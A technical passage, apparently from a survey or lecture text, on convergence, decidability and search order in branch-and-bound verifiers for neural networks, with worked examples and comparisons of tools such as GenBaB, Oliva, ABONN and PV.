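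Convergence depends on which neurons the search splits. When GenBaB splits a neuron, it leaves the other neurons' intervals unchanged, so a neuron that the search stops splitting keeps its remaining relaxation error. If the verifier instead recomputed every interval, splitting only the first layer of an ordinary layered network would suffice, because narrow intervals there would make all later ones narrow.

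This can happen even if the score predicts the effect of the next split perfectly. Let v range over [0, 1] and t over [0, 8π], and take

g = v² − v³ + sin t + cos t + 1.5.

The minimum is 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.086, so g > 0 holds. The relaxation bounds the sine and the cosine separately by −1, although they never reach −1 together. Halving the range of t leaves two full waves in each half, so the bound doesn't improve. Halving the range of v improves the bound on both halves whenever the search reaches an interval [0, w]. A search that always makes the split with the larger immediate gain will therefore split v forever on this branch, where its lower bound never rises above −0.5. Halving t twice would raise the contribution of the two waves by about 0.3, but the first of those splits gives no gain.

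A simple rule excludes such failures. On every branch, the search must split each neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation at least once in every N splits, for some fixed N, and each split must leave both pieces with at most, say, three quarters of the original width. The search can choose its other splits by any score. Shi and colleagues describe no rule of this kind, so their paper doesn't establish that GenBaB's bounds are consistent. With several hundred neurons, one round of forced splits takes several hundred splits along a single branch, so the rule would guarantee convergence in the limit but wouldn't help a search that has to finish in 300 seconds.

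### Step functions

Some networks use binary activations, which output only 0 or 1. Let π be the unit step, with π(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0 and π(x) = 1 for x > 0. Wechsung and Barton give an example in which branch-and-bound fails on such a function however small the boxes are. The function π(x) − π(x) is zero everywhere. But on any interval [−w, w], the step takes both values, so interval arithmetic gives

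[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

Convex relaxations do no better, giving bounds of −1 and 1 at x = 0 for every w. The error persists as the interval shrinks because the height of the jump stays the same. With a continuous activation, the bounds would still treat the two copies as independent, but the copies' ranges would shrink with the interval and the error would vanish.

Suppose a verifier must prove that g(z) = π(z) − π(z) + 0.5 is positive on [−1, 1], where π(z) is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z > 0. Splitting at zero settles the left half, where both steps are 0. On the right, every interval [0, w] has a lower bound of −0.5 because the verifier bounds the two steps separately. The search therefore keeps halving the interval next to zero and never proves that g is positive. Neither exhaustive subdivision nor best-first selection can prevent this.

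Splitting on the neuron's sign instead solves this example at once, because the step is constant on each side. If all other operations are piecewise linear, the tree is finite again. Even then, the network may not attain the minimum computed at a leaf. For example, the function g(z) = z + 0.5(1 − π(z)) on [0, 1] equals 0.5 at z = 0 and z everywhere else. It is always positive but gets arbitrarily close to zero, so it has no positive lower bound. A linear programme for the leaf z ≥ 0 with the step fixed at 1 returns a minimum of 0 at z = 0, where the network's actual margin is 0.5.

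### Restoring convergence for discontinuous functions

Horst and Tuy assume throughout that g is continuous. Wechsung and Barton replace this with weaker assumptions. First, g must be *lower semicontinuous*, which means that at a jump its value is no higher than the values it approaches from nearby. This guarantees that g attains its minimum on a closed box and rules out the last example. Second, as boxes shrink to a point, the interval computed for every intermediate quantity must approach the range of values the quantity takes there. The function π(x) − π(x) violates this assumption.

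With an exhaustive subdivision, the two assumptions make the lower bounds strongly consistent, so L_k converges to the minimum under bound-improving selection.

The upper bounds also need the positive-volume assumption mentioned with the convergence theorem. One of Wechsung and Barton's functions on [1, 6] violates this assumption because it equals 0 at x = 3 and is at least 1 everywhere else. Repeated halving of [1, 6] never produces the point 3, so a search that evaluates only midpoints and endpoints never finds a value below 1, even if its lower bounds converge to 0.

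The second assumption is the hardest to check, and Wechsung and Barton prove some sufficient conditions for it. For sums and products of quantities with jumps, it is enough that the surfaces on which the steps switch cross in general position, meaning that their gradients at the crossing point are linearly independent. Every combination of step values then occurs nearby, so interval arithmetic doesn't include impossible ones. In two dimensions, at most two surfaces can cross in this way. The function

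1 + π(x₁) + π(x₂) − π(x₁ + x₂)

has three switching lines through the origin. It takes only the values 1 and 2, but its interval bounds remain 0 and 3 on every square centred there.

Applying another function to a step's output can also violate the assumption. For example, cos(π(x) − 0.75) takes only two values, about 0.73 and 0.97, but interval arithmetic lets the step take any value between 0 and 1 and so gives an upper bound of 1. An increasing function such as a sigmoid avoids this problem if its interval rule evaluates the function at the two endpoints.

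The gap can persist in practice. In one case study, Wechsung and Barton tried to solve two versions of an optimisation problem for a system that switches between rules of motion. With a relative tolerance of 0.1, their convex relaxations solved both versions without any splitting, while interval bounds alone didn't solve them within 100,000 iterations. With tighter tolerances of 0.01 for one version and 0.0001 for the other, the relaxations failed too, because the discontinuities left a small gap between the bounds that splitting didn't remove.

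### Whether exact verification is decidable

For a ReLU network, linear programming can decide a property even when its minimum is exactly zero. No comparable method is known for activations built from the exponential function, and one may not exist. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) study networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic activation ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They prove that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if the answer to a question Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s is yes.

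Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether this remains true when statements may also use the exponential function, and the question is still open.

One direction of the equivalence is straightforward, because sigmoid, tanh and the logarithm can all be defined by formulas with exponentials. For the other direction, a network must express exponentials and products, which the logarithmic activation makes possible. For x ≥ 0, the equation y = ln(x + 1) is the same as x = eʸ − 1. For numbers a, b and c of at least 1, ab = c holds exactly when ln a + ln b = ln c, which is a linear condition on the outputs of three neurons. A verification query concerns only whether some input exists, whereas Tarski's statements may also contain "for all". Isac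 and colleagues therefore use a known theorem that every formula with exponentials has an equivalent containing only "there exists".

An earlier result suggests a positive answer. *Verisig* (2018), which introduced a verifier for systems with neural controllers, shows that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves a related result about training. If the network may use sine activations, no algorithm can decide whether some choice of weights brings the error below a threshold. With sigmoids, the problem is decidable if and only if an algorithm can decide the truth of existential statements about real numbers with exponentials.

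Tarski's question still appears to be open. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (April 2026) gives its status as unknown. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 7, includes nine groups of results in logic and computability, but none on this question.

For a margin on a box, Tarski's question matters only when the minimum margin is exactly zero. A search with convergent bounds and enough numerical precision settles every other case, and δ-complete verifiers avoid the exception by allowing a tolerance. Isac and colleagues note that computing the range of a network's output to within a given error is NP-complete for sigmoids, as it is for ReLUs.

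## Which region to split next: search order in working verifiers

Horst and Tuy's theorem requires a search to keep returning to a region with the smallest lower bound. Early network verifiers such as ReluVal proved properties without giving any region priority. They could do this because the theorem's selection condition is meant for finding the minimum of g, while a verifier needs only the sign of that minimum.

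### Proving a true property in any order

Suppose the minimum g* is positive and the bounds are consistent. The yes-or-no search splits a region only if its lower bound is zero or negative. If this search never ended, its tree would be infinite, and by König's lemma it would contain an endless chain S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … of regions that the search split. Every region in the chain has L(S_q) ≤ 0, and every value of g is at least g*, so

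u_q − L(S_q) ≥ g* > 0 for every q.

This contradicts consistency, so the search must end. Since no counterexample exists and the search can split every open region, it can only end with a proof. The argument holds for any selection rule, even if the bounds are not monotone.

Often the order doesn't affect the amount of work either. Suppose the bound on a region and the way the search splits it depend only on that region. Then, for a true property, the search splits a region exactly when that region and all its ancestors in the tree have lower bounds of zero or less, so every selection rule builds the same tree. For z − z² + 0.05, any order takes 8 splits.

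The order in which a verifier splits regions affects how much memory it needs. After 30 levels of halving, a depth-first search holds at most 31 open regions, while a breadth-first search may hold 2³⁰. The order can also change the search tree if regions share information. NeuralSAT, for example, uses contradictions found in one branch to prune others.

Apart from such cases, the order matters in two situations. If the property is false, the order determines whether and how soon the search finds a counterexample. If the search stops at a time limit, the order determines how tight the global lower bound is by then.

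### How depth-first search can miss a counterexample

Let g(x) = x(0.9 − x) on [0, 1]. The property g > 0 is false because g is negative for x > 0.9. Suppose the search bounds g on each interval by multiplying the interval for x by the interval for 0.9 − x, evaluates g at the midpoint, and discards the interval only if the lower bound on g is strictly positive.

A depth-first search that always explores the left half first will visit [0, 1/2], [0, 1/4], [0, 1/8] and so on. The lower bound on each of these intervals is 0, because x can be 0, so the search can't discard the interval. Since g is also positive at every midpoint, the search keeps closing in on x = 0 and never returns to [1/2, 1]. x = 0 is a counterexample, since g(0) = 0, but it is never a midpoint.

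Best-first search finds a counterexample after three splits:

| Interval | Lower bound | g at the midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −0.1 | 0.2 | split |
| [0, 1/2] | 0 | 0.1625 | left open |
| [1/2, 1] | −0.1 | 0.1125 | split |
| [1/2, 3/4] | 0.075 | – | certified |
| [3/4, 1] | −0.1 | 0.0219 | split |
| [3/4, 7/8] | 0.0188 | – | certified |
| [7/8, 1] | −0.1 | −0.0352 | counterexample at 0.9375 |

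The bounds are consistent in both searches. In the depth-first search, the best value found tends to 0, as do the lower bounds along the chain. The global lower bound stays at −0.1 because the search never splits [1/2, 1].

With consistent bounds, a search can run forever only if g is zero somewhere. The regions in the endless chain have lower bounds of at most zero, and the search has found only positive values of g. Since the gap between these bounds and values closes, both tend to zero. The best points found then accumulate at some point of the closed input box, and by continuity g is zero there.

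In the example, shifting g slightly up or down keeps the depth-first search from getting stuck in [0, 1/2]. Adding 0.001 gives that interval a positive lower bound, so the search discards it and moves on to the right half. Subtracting 0.001 makes g negative near x = 0, and the search finds a counterexample at 1/1024 after nine splits.

A continuous g that takes both signs must have a zero, so zeros are not rare. The trap also requires the search to approach a zero through points where g is positive, which can happen in two dimensions even where g changes sign. For example, let g(x, y) = y − x/4 on the unit square, and suppose a depth-first search halves the longest side, cuts x first when the sides are equal, and always continues with the half nearest the origin. Every box it visits contains counterexamples, but the search never finds one because the boxes' midpoints all lie above the line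 y = x/4. Best-first search finds one at (0.875, 0.125) after four splits.

If a search eventually splits every open region, it keeps splitting around any minimiser, and consistency then makes the best value found converge to g*, even if the search isn't best-first. A first-in-first-out queue meets this condition because it always takes the region that has waited longest. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) therefore describes a verifier with such a queue, interval bounds and bisection as complete, which is correct except when the minimum is exactly zero.

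With monotone bounds, any rule that eventually splits every open region is bound improving. Suppose S has the smallest lower bound at step k and the search splits it at step j. The global lower bound L_j can't be lower than it was at step k, so L_j ≥ L_k = L(S). S is still open at step j, so L_j ≤ L(S). Therefore L_j = L(S), and S still has the smallest lower bound when the search splits it.

### The best bound from a limited number of splits

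Best-first selection has a further advantage if a search may stop early. In *Optimization Bounds from the Branching Dual*, Benadé and Hooker (2019) prove that best-first search reaches any given lower bound with the smallest possible tree, and that no tree of the same size gives a better bound. Both results apply to problems whose variables have finitely many values. They assume that the choice of variable to split depends only on the choices made along the branch, and that a region's lower bound is never below its parent's.

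To prove a lower bound of λ, a tree must split every region it contains whose own bound is below λ. Best-first search splits only such regions until it reaches λ, so it wastes no splits. Benadé and Hooker's version splits all regions tied for the smallest bound before it continues. Tobias Achterberg had shown in 2007 that some best-first order solves a problem with the fewest nodes, but his result left open how to break ties.

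In the one-variable example z − z² + 0.05, best-first search raises the global lower bound from −0.95 to −0.075 after four splits, while depth-first search from the left reaches only −0.2. Both complete the proof at the eighth split. The intermediate bound is useful in reachability analysis, where a higher bound gives a tighter box.

Benadé and Hooker tested the method on the minimum bandwidth problem, which involves arranging a graph's vertices in a line so that the longest edge is as short as possible. Best-first search improved the bounds faster than depth-first or breadth-first search, but depth-first search kept far fewer open regions in memory.

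Best-first search can be slow to solve a problem completely when the program also learns from good upper bounds. For interval methods, Csendes studies a different rule. Let [L(S), M(S)] be the interval computed for g on a box S, and let f_k be an estimate of the global minimum at step k. The rule selects the box with the largest value of

(f_k − L(S)) / (M(S) − L(S)).

When f_k lies inside the interval, the score is the fraction of the interval below f_k. A large fraction suggests that the box may contain values that low. If f_k equals the global lower bound L_k, the box with the smallest lower bound scores zero and all others score less, so the rule reduces to best-first search.

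Csendes proves that the selected boxes converge only to global minimisers if there is a fixed δ < 1 such that

L_k ≤ f_k < L_k + δ(U_k − L_k)

at every step. The proof assumes monotone interval bounds that become exact as boxes shrink, and a balanced choice of the side to cut. The condition is sharp, because with δ = 1 the search can converge to a point that is not a minimiser.

The same condition makes the rule bound improving. Suppose L_k stayed below the limit of U_k because the search never split the box responsible. Then f_k would also stay a fixed distance below that limit. Along any chain of boxes that shrinks to a point, the lower bounds would eventually exceed f_k and the scores would turn negative. The unsplit box would still score at least zero, so the search would have to select it.

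Csendes compared the rules on eight difficult test functions and stopped each search if its list reached 20,000 boxes. Best-first search solved one problem. Setting f_k halfway between L_k and U_k solved two, and setting it to a minimum precomputed to four digits solved six. The order doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the last version also used the precomputed value as its initial upper bound and could discard more boxes from the start.

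### Looking for counterexamples first

Oliva, the verifier introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, splits ReLU neurons and first explores the regions most likely to contain a counterexample. An undecided region S has the score

λ · depth(S)/K + (1 − λ) · L(S)/L_min,

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, L_min is the most negative lower bound, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A very negative bound suggests that g may really be negative in the region. Depth counts because a region that remains undecided after many splits has fewer relaxed neurons that could cause a false alarm.

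The greedy version of Oliva always splits the region with the highest score. A second version uses *simulated annealing*, a search method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later. At each fork on the way down the tree, it picks a branch at random with probability exp(−Δ/T) and otherwise follows the one with the higher score. Δ is the difference between the two branches' scores, and the temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% per round.

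The greedy version is best-first search when λ = 0, and therefore bound improving, but it isn't guaranteed to be bound improving when λ > 0. In an infinite tree, the depth term could grow without limit and keep the search in one branch forever. But a ReLU tree is finite and Oliva computes its bounds by linear programming, so both versions always finish.

At the default λ = 0.5, the greedy order is probably close to best-first search. On a network with 6,244 ReLUs, 62 extra levels of depth raise the score only as much as a 1% change in the ratio L(S)/L_min. On 25 test problems for this network, the average speed-up over a first-in-first-out queue was 3.39 with λ = 0, 4.69 with λ = 0.5 and 4.13 with λ = 1, which orders regions by depth alone.

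Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, use the same score in a verifier called ABONN, but combine it with *Monte Carlo tree search*. This method favours promising branches and gives a bonus to those it has explored less. At each fork, ABONN follows the branch with the larger value of

R + c√(2 ln N / n),

where R is the highest score recorded in the branch, N is the number of regions explored below the fork, n is the number explored in that branch, and c = 0.2.

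If the scores stay bounded, the bonus eventually sends the search into every undecided branch, because ln N grows without limit while n stays fixed for a branch that isn't being explored. With monotone bounds, the rule would then be bound improving even in an infinite tree. But the bonus grows very slowly. It overcomes a score difference of 0.5 only when N reaches about 62 for a branch with one explored region, or about 4 × 10¹³ for a branch with ten.

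Both studies tested robustness on two fully connected MNIST networks and three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The baseline uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons as Oliva and ABONN, but takes regions from a first-in-first-out queue. The table gives the number of problems solved, and its two columns cover different sets of problems.

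| Verifier | Oliva study (690 problems) | ABONN study (552 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | 276 | 230 |
| α,β-CROWN | 307 | 249 |
| NeuralSAT | 343 | – |
| Oliva, greedy | 539 | – |
| Oliva, annealing | 510 | – |
| ABONN | – | 397 |

The comparison with the baseline is the fairest. The studies list an eight-core processor with 16 GB of memory and no GPU, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its speed depends on processing many regions in parallel on a GPU.

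The gains came almost entirely from the CIFAR-10 networks, where ABONN solved 248 problems and the baseline solved 76. On MNIST, ABONN solved 149 and the baseline 154. Greedy Oliva was up to 81 times faster than the baseline on individual problems, but it was much slower on some, and its median speed-up was 2.2 times.

If the order-independence argument is right, false properties should account for the gain. Oliva's results are mostly consistent with this. For false properties, the average speed-up was between 1.3 and 6.0, depending on the network and the version of Oliva. For true properties, it was between 0.8 and 1.5.

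ABONN's results agree on one of the MNIST networks, where it was faster on false properties and about equal on true ones, but on a CIFAR-10 network it was faster on true properties too. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that exploring the tree in a different order led to better neuron choices. But they define the choice of neuron as a function of the splits already made on the branch. Under that definition, every order builds the same tree, so the order can't reduce the number of splits needed for a proof. The choice must also have depended on something else, or the two programs must have differed in some other way.

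### Selecting regions in batches

A verifier that runs on a GPU selects many regions at once. The selection is bound improving if every batch includes a region with the smallest lower bound, so the rest of the batch can serve another purpose. *PaNGEA* (2026) describes a GPU solver for integer programming that fills half of each batch with the regions that have the smallest lower bounds and the other half with those that have the largest. The aim is to raise the global lower bound and search for good solutions at the same time.

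α,β-CROWN also works in batches. When all open regions fit into one batch, a verifier can split them all and the order has no effect. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a GPU can process tens of thousands of regions at once, so this may be common on easier problems.

The selection rule matters once the list has more regions than fit in a batch. For ReLU networks, it affects only the time to an answer, because the tree is finite. When α,β-CROWN splits inputs or smooth neurons, guaranteeing that the search finds every counterexample with a negative margin also requires that no region is skipped forever. Including the region with the smallest lower bound in every batch is enough if the bounds are consistent and monotone.

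### When every region counts

Some questions concern how often a network behaves in a certain way, so a single counterexample doesn't settle them. *Demographic parity*, for example, compares a job-screening network's acceptance rates for a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one. A common requirement is that the first rate be at least 80% of the second. Boetius and colleagues verify such requirements with PV, a branch-and-bound search that bounds probabilities.

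Suppose the inputs follow a known distribution, and let p be the probability that g(x) ≥ 0. The search computes a lower and an upper bound on g for each box. Let ℓ be the total probability of the boxes whose lower bound is at least zero, all of which counts towards p. Let u be 1 minus the total probability of the boxes whose upper bound is negative, none of which counts towards p. Then ℓ ≤ p ≤ u, and u − ℓ is the probability of the boxes that remain undecided.

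A simple example is g(x) = x(0.9 − x) with x uniform on [0, 1], where p = 0.9. The first three splits show that g ≥ 0 on [0, 1/2], [1/2, 3/4] and [3/4, 7/8], so ℓ = 0.875. The fourth shows that g is negative on [15/16, 1], so u = 0.9375. The only undecided interval is [7/8, 15/16], whose width of 0.0625 is the gap between the two bounds.

PV's selection rule, SelectProb, picks the most probable undecided boxes, because deciding them would close the gap fastest. It ignores the lower bounds on g. In a search for the minimum of g with monotone bounds, the rule would still be bound improving if every box had positive probability, because it would eventually reach every box. But PV converges only if the total probability of the undecided boxes goes to zero, and the smallest lower bound doesn't determine that total.

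To verify a requirement such as demographic parity, PV runs one search for each probability involved and combines the results by interval arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues prove that it always reaches an answer under four conditions:

1. The requirement does not hold with exact equality, and the inputs with g(x) = 0 have total probability zero.
2. The bounds on g become exact as a box shrinks to a point.
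3. The splitting rule keeps shortening every side of the boxes.
4. The selection rule eventually picks every undecided box that has positive probability.

Interval arithmetic and CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, satisfy the second condition. SelectProb satisfies the fourth condition because repeated splitting makes the probability of each piece approach zero, so any box with positive probability eventually reaches the front of the queue.

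The formal version of the third condition is too weak for the proof. It requires only that, for each side of each box, some later piece is shorter along that side. A rule could meet it by cutting one coordinate in increasingly rare pieces and never cutting it on half of the input set, where the bounds might then never become exact. The proof needs every side to shrink along every branch that remains open. Halving the longest side achieves this.

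The experiments used a different splitting rule, BaBSB, which uses interval arithmetic to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the bounds. This rule performed best, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Boetius and colleagues therefore also describe a version that cuts the longest side at every k-th level of the tree. This version meets the theorem's condition and performs about as well.

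On small networks with two or three inputs and a 15-minute limit, PV solved four more problems than FairSquare, an earlier verifier for fairness properties. On the problems that both solved, PV's median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44. In a robustness study of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with a reported 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, on more powerful hardware. On a new fairness benchmark with between one and eight inputs, PV solved seven of eight problems within an hour.
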